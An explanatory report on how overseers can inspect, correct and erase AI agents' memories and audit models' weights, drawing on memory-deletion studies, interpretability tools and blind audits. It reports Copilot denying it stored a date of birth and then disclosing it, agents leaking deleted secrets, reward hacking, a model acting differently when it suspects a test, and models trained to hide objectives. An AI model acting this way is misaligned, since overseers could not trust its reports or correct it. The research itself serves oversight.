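| Claude | 25.3% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 2.1% |
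| Replika | 38.6% | 9.6 points | 13.4% | 15.4% |

The average gap depends heavily on Gemini and Copilot, whose pages showed none of the attributes. For the other three agents, the average is 13.6 points. Claude's page was incomplete even though its gap was zero. The page showed 25.3% of the attributes, while the page and the answers together revealed 31.3%, so a few appeared only in answers. The gap compares only totals, so it can be zero even when the page and the answers reveal different attributes.

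Asking the agent what it remembers was not a good substitute for the page. Specific questions revealed 19.0 points more than this general one. The wording also mattered. In one case, Copilot denied storing a persona's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it when prompted indirectly, so an overseer can't treat an agent's "no" as proof that the information is gone.

A supervisor who asked about each fact only once would also have missed a lot. The counts of stored attributes seem to include any that appeared in at least one answer. For ChatGPT, specific questions drew out about 71% of the attributes at least once, but only 35.0% of the individual answers contained the right one.

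All five agents disclosed something after complete deletion. Gemini answered no specific questions correctly in accounts where the user had never asked it to remember anything, but it still leaked information under less direct prompts. Some disclosures were very personal. ChatGPT still revealed a persona's bowel disease and estrangement from their parents, and Replika often disclosed mental health problems.

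One possible explanation is lucky guessing. The paper describes no control accounts that never received the attributes, which would have shown how often an agent guesses right. Jarin and colleagues instead relied on rare values and unusual combinations, and used GPT-2, an older model, to check that the values were improbable. This makes it implausible that an agent guessed a specific disease, but it is a weaker safeguard for attributes with only a few likely values, such as relationship status or alcohol use. The near-zero results for Gemini and Claude are some evidence that guessing was hard, unless those agents were less willing to try.

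Slow deletion may be a bigger problem for the interpretation. OpenAI warns on its help page that deletion takes time to spread through its systems. When a user turns off the use of chat history, the company may take up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT learned from it, so some of the apparent leakage after 48 hours could have been temporary. The same doubt applies to the 21.2-point gap. The researchers measured it after deleting the chats, and some "hidden" memory could have been chat material that OpenAI had not yet cleared.

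Other results are hard to explain either way. In accounts where no one asked Copilot to remember anything, complete deletion reduced correct answers only from 24.8% to 23.8%. In a second set of Copilot accounts, correct answers fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers repeated the steps for deleting chats, and correct answers still fell from 10.3% to zero. The study used two personas, so the figures for any one agent are rough.

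The audit's findings are also partly out of date. Gemini's Memory summary came out after the audit, and OpenAI was still rolling out its new design while the researchers collected data. But OpenAI's own description of its summary agrees with the general finding that a memory page can omit facts the agent can produce.

The audit used a second set of accounts to test whether pasted text can make an agent store things the user never meant to save. Pasted text raised the share of attributes stored across the five agents from 48.9% to 57.6%, with the largest increase for Copilot. This is a concern for any agent that reads documents from outsiders, including one that handles benefit claims. The audit also found that an agent can disclose stored details through its actions. In a small demonstration with Gemini, emails to a third party disclosed a stored attribute 31.9% of the time, although nobody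 had mentioned it in the current chat.

### Making a correction hold

Suppose the supervisor at the benefits office corrects the lesson about employer X to "three forged payslips in March, out of 400 checked". This edit is simple in a store of text entries. The software replaces the text and recomputes the embedding that searches use. If the developer forgets the second step, searches will still match the entry by its old wording. A session that is already running may also have the old entry in its prompt. When a user asks Claude in a chat to change a memory, for example, the change takes effect from the next conversation.

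Editing the text is more reliable than telling the agent about the mistake, which leaves a model to write the new entry and possibly get it wrong. The supervisor still has to consider which people, tasks and period the entry covers. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so a fix in one project may not reach another. An office with one project for housing and one for disability would have to check both. A correction can also be too broad. "Trust payslips from employer X" would be as careless as the original lesson. The supervisor's version is better because it gives a month and a number, and it could also include a review date.

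After a supervisor corrects one entry, others may still contain the old claim, and finding them all can be hard. If the agent's weekly summary is one of them, a search can put both versions into the same prompt, and the model may follow the wrong one. Telling the model to follow the newest entry doesn't help much, because the agent's next summary will be newer than the correction and may repeat the old claim.

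Some systems use scores instead. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe one such design in Lita, a companion agent they built. An observation about a user starts with a confidence of 0.3. Each later observation that matches it adds 0.1, and each one that contradicts it takes away 0.15. If an overseer's correction counted as an ordinary observation under these rules, a wrong entry would fall to 0.15, and two further matches would take it above where it started:

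$$0.3 - 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.35$$

The matches might not even be new evidence. If the weekly summary that repeats the lesson counts as an observation, the agent is confirming its own claim. An overseer's correction should probably outrank anything the agent writes until a person withdraws the correction.

The agent may also write the old version back. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to remove a saved memory to also delete the chat where they first shared the information. It warns that if they turn memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. The benefits office can't delete the three case files, because they are genuine records that it has to keep, so the agent might read them again at the end of June and draw the same lesson.

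DeChant's ban on editing would stop the agent from overwriting the supervisor's entry, but the agent could still form a new memory that repeats the old claim. To prevent this, the software could compare each new memory with the overseer's corrections before saving it, and send close matches to a person. This check would miss some rewordings. It also shouldn't block matches automatically, because the old claim might become true. For example, if fifty forged payslips from employer X arrive in July, the supervisor needs to know.

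### Should the law require an editable memory?

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, argue that regulators could require certain features in agents' interfaces. They examined 22 systems, including commercial products and research prototypes, and identified six candidate features. One is a memory that users can inspect, change, add to and delete from. Governments already regulate some interfaces. Marketing emails in the US, UK, EU and Canada, for example, must have a one-click unsubscribe button.

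Part of the attraction is that a rule about the interface can force changes in the system behind it. A company can't offer an edit button for memory without building some way to edit memory. The deletion results in *FORGETMENOT* suggest that this works only up to a point, since every agent had some kind of deletion control and every agent still leaked. Feng and colleagues are also concerned that companies might hide the controls deep in a settings menu, and they suggest a rule on the number of clicks. (The paper has "a minimum number of clicks", which presumably should be a maximum.)

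They advise policymakers to start with the features that companies have least reason to build voluntarily. By that test, a basic memory page is less urgent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built one. Companies have less incentive to make the page complete, keep a history of changes or ensure that corrections last. Jarin and colleagues come closer to this by recommending that providers disclose all information associated with a user that can influence the agent's later behaviour, and that the agent be unable to retrieve or use anything the user has deleted.

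Feng and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes and independent evaluators develop tests for compliance. They could use the audit's method of giving the agent known facts, comparing them with the memory page, deleting them and asking again. A regulator should add the control accounts that the audit lacked and repeat the questions after 30 days.

Even a complete list of what is in memory doesn't show which entries the agent used. If the profile of employer X is one of 2,000 entries, the supervisor could read them all and still not know which led to the hold on the woman's claim. A list of current contents also gives little idea of whether the memory is working properly.

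Nine colleagues of Ikeda and Ishikawa used Lita for about a month. They could list what it had stored about them, but they couldn't see what it had written or discarded. The logs later showed that two of its three layers of memory had never merged a new observation with an existing one, because the software looked for matching words by splitting text at spaces and the Japanese entries had none. The store of users' behaviour patterns had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Even so, the users rated Lita's memory at or above the midpoint of the scale. Nine people at the developers' own company can't represent users in general, but the logs show the fault regardless of the sample size.

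A log of every write would have exposed that fault much earlier. If the benefits agent also logged every retrieval, the supervisor could narrow the search from 2,000 entries to the few that were in the prompt when the agent recommended the hold. Some of those may not have affected the recommendation, so the supervisor would still have to compare the agent's recommendations with and without each entry.

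## Can a memory be erased once the agent has built others from it?

Software can completely erase a memory that the agent has used to build others only if it recorded which items were in the prompt each time the agent wrote something. Without that record, deletion usually removes the item a person selects but leaves most of what the agent derived from it.

### Where one case note ends up

Suppose one of the three payslips that a caseworker marked as forged in March turns out to be genuine. Mr Brandt, the claimant who sent it, asks the office to erase the note calling it a forgery, and the office agrees. By then, traces of the note may also be in:

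- the lesson "payslips from employer X are often forged", the weekly summary and the profile of employer X
- the embeddings of all these texts
- the index file that the software uses to search the embeddings
- free space in the database file, where the text of a deleted row can stay until new data overwrites it
- last night's backup

Deleting the note doesn't change the texts the agent wrote from it. The note's embedding can also remain, because some common index files only mark a deleted entry as deleted, and someone who obtains an embedding can often reconstruct much of the text behind it. Ding and colleagues call this kind of deletion "a retrieval edit, not an erasure". Information or influence that outlasts the item it came from is called residue.

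Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory system for agents, can keep deleted information in storage. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, searched for the memories about those secrets and deleted every match. No live memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three were still in mem0's files. One reason is that mem0 keeps a history of changes, and deleting a memory writes its old text there.

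Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that deleting a source record or an item from memory does not establish that its influence is gone. In their scheme, a removal request must also cover anything that could bring the information back. For example, if the office's server fails in August and a technician restores a July backup, Mr Brandt's note will come back too.

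### What an agent still discloses after a deletion

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would still reveal a secret after the message containing it was deleted. They ran each invented user profile twice. In one run, the agent received a secret code, software built a summary from the stored messages, and the researchers then deleted the message with the code. The other run followed the same steps with a neutral message in place of the secret. They then asked the agent for the code once and counted only an exact answer.

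Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the right code for 68% of 200 profiles and for 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secret. It never gave the code in runs where it had not received it. The audit of commercial assistants by Jarin and colleagues had no such control, so this result is clearer evidence that an agent can disclose what someone has deleted.

When the agent's memory held only separate messages and no summary, the deleted code never came back. The code must therefore have come from the summary, which the software made by joining the messages word for word. The two-thirds figure mainly measures how well the model can answer from a copy that the deletion missed, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary summary preserves a secret.

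The experiments by Ameur and colleagues are more informative about that, because their models wrote their own summaries and facts from long conversations. A model with 1.5 billion weights copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into derived memories, and one with 7 billion weights copied 60 of 71.

An agent can also disclose a secret when no complete copy survives. In a separate test, Saleh and colleagues split each code into a region, a word and a number, stored the parts in separate records, and made the rule for joining them public. Three small models disclosed the full code in 62% to 99% of cases when asked one question. When the researchers left out the number, no model produced the full code, but the models still disclosed the other two parts in most cases, which an auditor who tests only for the full code would miss.

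Deleting by lineage worked much better. The researchers removed every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages. Recovery of the secret then fell to zero in every setting where ordinary deletion had left it recoverable.

They also tried a filter that refused to save any new memory containing the exact secret. It stopped the agent from saving the secret again, but the agent still disclosed it because the old summary remained. An office that relies on such a filter to protect a correction would need to clean out the existing memories first.

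With one answer format, the scoring software looked for the answer in the wrong field. The official score therefore showed no recoveries for two of the models, although their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. An overseer who commissions such a test should ask to see the replies as well as the score.

The study's success with lineage has limits. The models were far weaker than current ones, the secrets were artificial strings, and the software had a perfect record of each summary's sources. In a working system, a note about a person can survive as a paraphrase that exact matching would miss, and the record of sources may have gaps.

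Existing memory systems do badly when a user asks the agent to forget something. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put 135 such requests into long invented conversations and tested six systems. They checked whether each system had stored the information, whether it then lost that information, whether unrelated memories survived, and whether indirect questions or tricks could still extract what the user wanted forgotten. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, or about two of the 135. The test is strict, and the designers of these systems had concentrated on recall, but the systems still either left the information easy to extract or deleted far more than the user had asked.

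### Deleting by lineage

Ameur and colleagues propose a method called Linera. When the agent writes a memory, Linera counts everything in the prompt as a parent of that memory, whether or not the new text seems to use it. The software can apply this rule without access to the model's internals, because it only has to record what went into the prompt.

The *lineage closure* of an item is the item itself plus everything derived from it, directly or through other memories. For Mr Brandt's note, this includes at least:

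$$\mathrm{Cl}(\text{note}) \supseteq \{\text{note},\ \text{lesson},\ \text{weekly summary},\ \text{profile of employer X}\}$$

It also includes anything the agent remembered about the woman's housing claim in May, because the profile was in that prompt. A new memory can depend only on the prompt, the model's weights and chance, so it can't have taken its content from the note if neither the note nor anything derived from it was in the prompt.

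Even if the software finds and deletes the whole closure, old copies remain in backups. Linera deals with these by encrypting every item under its own key:

1. The software computes the key of each source record from a master key $S$ and the record's random tag $t$. Call the result $F(S,t)$.
2. It computes the key of a derived memory $d$ by mixing the keys of all its parents with a value of its own, using a one-way function $H$:

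$$k_d = H\big(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}, F(S,t_d)\big)$$

3. To erase the note, the software "punctures" the master key. The new master key can still produce every value of $F$ except the one for the note.
4. Nobody can now compute the note's key. The lesson's key depends on the note's key, the summary's key on the lesson's, and the profile's key on the summary's. All of them become unreadable together, including the copies in backups, and the software doesn't have to find them.

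Puncturing is possible because the master key is the top of a tree of random-looking numbers, in which each number generates the two below it. $F$'s values are at the bottom. The software discards every number on the path from the top to the note's value and keeps the numbers that branch off that path, which are enough to regenerate all the other values.

Every copy of the old master key must be destroyed. If the nightly backup contains it, anyone who steals the backup can read everything again. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the key in a hardware security module or a sealed file, separate from the ordinary backups.

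The test used ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets, such as door codes. The model with 7 billion weights wrote memories from these conversations. After the software erased the messages containing the secrets, a simulated attacker received every file and the current keys.

| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Delete the message from the database | 70 |
| Destroy the message's own key | 67 |
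| Linera, counting only the three most similar items in the prompt as parents | 13 |
| Linera, counting everything in the prompt as a parent | 0 |

When each message had its own key, all 67 leaks came from copies the model itself had made. In the 13 cases under the narrower lineage rule, the attacker learned what a secret was about but not the secret itself. That is still a leak, and the topic itself may be sensitive if the erased note concerns an illness or a suspicion of fraud.

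Ameur and colleagues also prove that the strict rule protects the whole closure. The proof assumes that the software has access to the entire prompt, so the guarantee wouldn't hold if a tool read the memory by another route. It also doesn't cover copies that someone made outside the system, other messages that repeat the secret, or anything the model's weights have absorbed.

### The price of complete erasure

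The strict rule also destroys many memories that never used the forgotten item. Suppose a memory draws on $f$ source records, including those it reaches through earlier summaries, and the software forgets a random share $p$ of all records. Each record survives with probability $1-p$, and the memory survives only if all $f$ of them do:

$$P(\text{memory survives}) = (1-p)^f$$

With $p$ = 1%, this gives

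$$0.99^{130} \approx 0.27 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{4} \approx 0.96$$

Forgetting 1% of records destroys about 73% of memories that draw on 130 records each, but only about 4% of those that draw on four.

Ameur and colleagues measured almost exactly these losses. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. Those memories each drew on about 180 messages on average, and the formula predicts an 84% loss for that number. The real loss was smaller because the number of sources varied, and memories with few sources survive much more often. When the model wrote from windows of four consecutive messages and read no earlier memories, the loss was 3.8%.

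The formula assumes that people request deletions of records at random. Requests at a benefits office would probably cluster, since one claimant's notes tend to come from the same few sessions. Deleting those notes together should do less damage than deleting the same number of scattered notes.

One remedy for the losses is re-derivation, in which the model rewrites the lost memories from the surviving sources and memories. Another is to keep the writing windows small from the start. The table shows how well the model answered questions from its derived memories, scoring only questions whose evidence had survived. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match.

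| What the model wrote from | Nothing forgotten | 1% forgotten | 1%, after rewriting | 10% forgotten | 10%, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions and earlier summaries | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Windows of four messages | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Rewriting restored the scores in both cases. For whole sessions, it took 19 minutes after 1% of the messages were forgotten and 27 minutes after 10% were forgotten. The small windows gave better answers even before any forgetting, so they look preferable on this evidence.

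Small windows have drawbacks that these scores don't measure. The model copied more secrets word for word from short windows (68 of 71, against 60), so a developer who adopts them without deleting by lineage makes leaks slightly more likely. An agent that sees four messages at a time also can't draw a lesson from three case files that arrived on different days. Ameur and colleagues tested recall of conversations, which doesn't measure that loss. The benefits office might even be better off without such lessons, because staff who want to know how often payslips from employer X are forged could count the cases in the office's database and count again whenever someone removes a mistaken note.

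Many current systems don't use small windows. By default, mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to mem0 and forgot the messages containing the secrets, only 1 of 11 memories survived. In a longer run, only 3 of 130 survived.

Rewriting also doesn't guarantee a better lesson. With Mr Brandt's note gone, the agent may well draw the same conclusion from the two remaining case files. The erasure would still have worked, because the new lesson would not be based on the note.

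### Withdrawing and rebuilding

Overseers will often want to replace a wrong source and keep the agent working, which doesn't require making anything unreadable. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoRepair*, propose a procedure that covers both deletions and corrections:

1. Withdraw the wrong item and its whole closure from use.
2. Build replacements from the remaining sources, the correction if there is one, and any memories already repaired.
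3. Test each replacement.
4. Put a replacement into service only if it passes and every repaired memory it relies on has passed too.

The withdrawal has to come first, or the agent will keep using the old profile of employer X during the repair. The drawback is that the agent has no profile of X for a while.

Rebuilding every descendant can be expensive, so MemoRepair chooses which ones are worth it. Let $w_i$ be the value of rebuilding item $i$, $c_i$ the cost, and $x_i$ equal 1 if the software rebuilds it and 0 if not. The software then solves

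$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. The constraint prevents it from rebuilding the profile without the weekly summary that the profile needs.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on records of agents that used tools and worked on long tasks. After a source had changed, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, because it withdraws the whole closure. On the tool-use tasks, it then restored 22% of the potentially repairable descendants after a deletion and 45% after a correction. On the long tasks, it restored 5% and 33%. Repair is easier after a correction, presumably because the correction supplies something to rebuild from. The selection step recovered 91% to 94% of what rebuilding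 everything would have recovered, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

The procedure is very sensitive to gaps in the lineage because a single missing link can hide everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% raised that to 61.8%.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) uses the same kind of lineage for conversations but tries to keep the closures small. Many assistants include the latest exchange in every prompt. Each message then becomes a parent of the next reply, so deleting one message means deleting everything after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, instead adds only the five past messages most similar to the user's question, and only if they are similar enough.

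In a test with 100 invented people, a small OpenAI model with ordinary memory still answered 96% of questions about facts the user had asked it to remove. With DeLLM it answered 2.5%, close to the 1% it answered with no memory. Answers about the remaining facts stayed correct.

Ohrimenko also compared lineage with the simpler method of searching for messages similar to the unwanted fact and deleting them. On 20 of the invented people, a loose search reduced correct answers about deleted facts to 9%, but also reduced those about other facts from 100% to 86%. To delete as thoroughly as DeLLM, the search had to be so broad that the model could answer only 25.8% of the other questions. Similarity works poorly in place of lineage because a reply can depend on a fact without resembling it.

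DeLLM doesn't encrypt anything, so it offers less protection than Linera against someone who steals a backup. However, Ohrimenko usefully suggests that the system could list every item it would remove, explain how each depends on the original, and ask an overseer to confirm before deleting anything. A supervisor who saw that deleting Mr Brandt's note would also delete forty memories could have the agent rewrite them first.

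### What lineage can't reach

Lineage connects a note to whatever the agent wrote from it, but not to other source records about the same facts. After the office erases Mr Brandt's note, it may still hold a letter inviting him to an interview with the fraud team and a request for employer X to confirm his wages. Neither mentions a forged payslip, but together they make the suspicion fairly obvious.

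*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 secrets in long invented conversations. For each secret, the researchers also wrote ordinary messages that never state it but together reveal it. In one type of case, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse. The researchers then deleted the message that disclosed the secret and everything derived from it. In the simplest memory design, the share of questions the agent could answer through its own search fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when they gave the same model all the surviving records relevant to the secret, it still answered 85–99% correctly across five designs.

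Deleting more messages helped less than it should have. Removing at most five well-chosen messages would have broken every chain of inference to any one secret. But when a model chose ten extra messages to delete from the twenty closest search results, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. Much of the problem was that the search had not found the right messages.

These rates don't apply to secrets in general, because Zhang and colleagues designed each secret to be recoverable by several routes. The result still limits what an office can promise Mr Brandt. It can tell him that it has erased the note and everything the agent derived from it, but not that nobody could work out what the note said.

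A memory made of a model's internal numbers has a similar problem. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, stored conversations as rows of these numbers and deleted an exchange by excluding its rows. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh told it to forget. But an attacker could still tell the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced later rows. If everything the writer of a memory saw counts as a parent of that memory, those later rows would also have to be deleted.

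### Erasure and the audit record

Complete erasure can destroy evidence that someone needs. Suppose the woman whose housing claim went on hold in May appeals in September. If the office has erased the profile of employer X and every copy of it, it may be unable to explain the hold, and she may be unable to show that the hold was based on a mistake.

One answer is to keep old memories where the agent can't use them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kumiho, a system that never changes a stored version. It marks which version is current and leaves withdrawn ones out of normal searches, so an auditor can follow the whole history. Ohrimenko also allows for marking messages as removed instead of erasing them. Keeping the old text works for corrections, but it doesn't satisfy a person's right to have that text erased.

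Another answer is to erase the content but keep proof of what happened. *aiAuthZ*, a system for controlling what agents may do, keeps a log in which each row contains a hash of the row before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, so an auditor can detect altered or missing rows. After the retention period, the software wipes the encrypted content but keeps the row, the content's fingerprint and the decision. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), it is then still possible to prove that each decision was made and what its outcome was. In September, the office could prove when the agent recommended the hold, but not what the profile had contained.

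*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar log, warns that destroying the key to a single entry achieves nothing if the software can recompute that key from a longer-lived one. The paper also leaves open whether destroying keys counts as erasure under the GDPR. A fingerprint can also reveal erased content if the content is short. Someone who suspects that the erased entry read "payslip forged" can compute the fingerprint of that phrase and see whether it matches. The software can prevent this by including a secret value in the calculation and destroying that value along with the content.

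Linera similarly leaves a readable list of which memory came from which after an erasure, along with the memories' sizes and dates. Ameur and colleagues rightly count this as a leak, but an auditor could combine the list with a log of which memories the agent retrieved for each claim to identify the decisions that may have depended on the erased note.

The office can avoid much of the conflict by correcting decisions before it erases Mr Brandt's note. The supervisor should first use the lineage to find the affected claims, reopen them and record the reasons for any changed decision. The office then has much less reason to keep the note. If an appeal is still possible and the law allows the office to keep the text, it could hold a locked copy that the agent can't retrieve and set a date for destroying the key.

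## Can an overseer read a model's weights and correct what is wrong in them?

Specialists with access to a model can often find clues to what it has learned, but nobody can read its weights like a note. Specialists can also change a single answer by altering the weights directly. Such a change often leaves the answers to closely related questions uncorrected and alters the answers to unrelated ones, so it is much less dependable than correcting a written record.

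Suppose the software firm has fine-tuned the benefits agent's model on a year of the office's case notes. The supervisor deletes every stored memory about employer X, but the agent still recommends holding claims from X's staff. The supervisor wants to know whether the suspicion is in the model's weights, and whether somebody can correct that one fault without changing the rest.

Most tools for reading a model measure its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a text. They can therefore reveal only what is active on the texts an investigator chooses to run.

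### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one chosen concept in a model's activations. To build one for "suspected forgery", an engineer runs the model on some texts that involve the suspicion and some that don't, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. A common method is to subtract one group's average from the other's, which gives a direction $u$:

$$u = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

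For a new text, the software computes the score $u \cdot h$ and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. This takes so little computation that a developer can run a probe on every word a model processes.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes for reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models, found this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs when it gave three open models three common tests for agents. Its probes caught cases that another language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. The researchers had used simple invented code examples to find the direction the probes use. To check what it represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests. This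 is a good sign, because a direction that only tracked a quirk of the code examples would not pick out such a text.

Steering is a stronger check. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and see whether behaviour changes. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios, but it often wrote that it suspected a test. When researchers steered it away from directions linked to that suspicion, harmful actions rose to 8% or 9% in the worst settings, while steering with random directions had no such effect.

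Probes mislead mainly because they detect that a concept is present, not what the model does with it. A letter in which a claimant denies forging a payslip could set off the forgery probe. A direction may also stop working on a different kind of text, so the engineer should test it on real claims as well as on the examples used to build it. Henry reports that Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for, so the forgery probe would not show the supervisor that the model had also learned to distrust part-time workers.

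### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts that nobody has named in advance. It is a small network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a long list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ Ah + a), \qquad \hat h = Bf + b$$

Training sets the numbers in $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

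The first term penalises a poor reconstruction $\hat h$, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each column of $B$ is a direction in the model's activations, so an SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. A person or a language model then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Researchers check an SAE by measuring how well it rebuilds the activations and by steering the model with its features. Neither check guarantees that a feature's name is right, because the name is a guess from a few examples that strongly activate the feature. The list of features can also have gaps. An SAE trained on general text might have a feature for forged documents but none for employer X.

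Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAEs did, and it lowered the priority of its SAE research. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described the team's wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to narrower problems where it could measure progress.

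*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) goes further and questions whether the activations need untangling at all. It argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was misread and that people can study most neurons directly. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job, often with small offshoots, though Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job. If larger audits confirm it, overseers' specialists would have an easier starting point, but they would still need to work out how thousands of neurons combine to produce one recommendation.

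### Tools that turn activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the design from *Activation Oracles* (2025), an engineer records activations from the model under study, inserts them at placeholders in the oracle's prompt, and then adds a question in ordinary language. A supervisor might ask, "Does the model regard this payslip as suspicious?"

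Questioning an oracle is convenient but risky, because the question itself gives it material for a plausible guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers come with no sign of certainty, and oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list invented details and vagueness as further problems. They also warn that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which makes a correct answer weak evidence about the model's own state. Their improved training made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. A "no" can also be misleading, because fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

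Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the leading question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

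$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

To score the result, the researchers compare this error with $\mathcal L_0$, the error of a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathcal L_0}$$

Always guessing the average therefore scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. The texts still contain false statements, which did not become rarer with training. In one example, an NLA wrongly described a rhyming couplet about a carrot as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". An investigator can catch that mistake by reading the couplet, but has no original to check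 when the text describes the model's reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that statements repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. If NLA texts mentioned an unreliable employer at many points in a claim, the supervisor would have a reason to investigate, but a single mention would be weak evidence.

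The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects behaviour. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of the couplet, the NLA's description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

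The most useful case for an overseer involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA texts mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they found such examples when they looked.

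### Blind tests with planted traits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a trait without being told what it was. The researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. First, they gave it invented research papers describing 52 such errors, including one that gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide why it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. The fourth was the only one without access to the weights or the training data.

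That was one model and four teams, too few for a reliable success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and made 56 models for it to examine. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

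| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added little overall. On one model that was hostile to AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but activation oracles reached 14 and two of the outside tools reached 15. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort investigating those faults.

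Success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Some had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from examples of it in conversations. When the training against confession was milder, tools that read or steer activations raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but barely changed it on the others. When that training was stricter, the tools made results slightly worse. The average success rate was lowest, at 22.2%, for models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training.

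A model fine-tuned on the office's case notes would have learned mostly from examples, which is discouraging, but nobody would have trained it to hide what it learned. Simple questioning might therefore work better than it did in *AuditBench*. The supervisor also can't learn from the test how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none, because every model in it had a planted behaviour.

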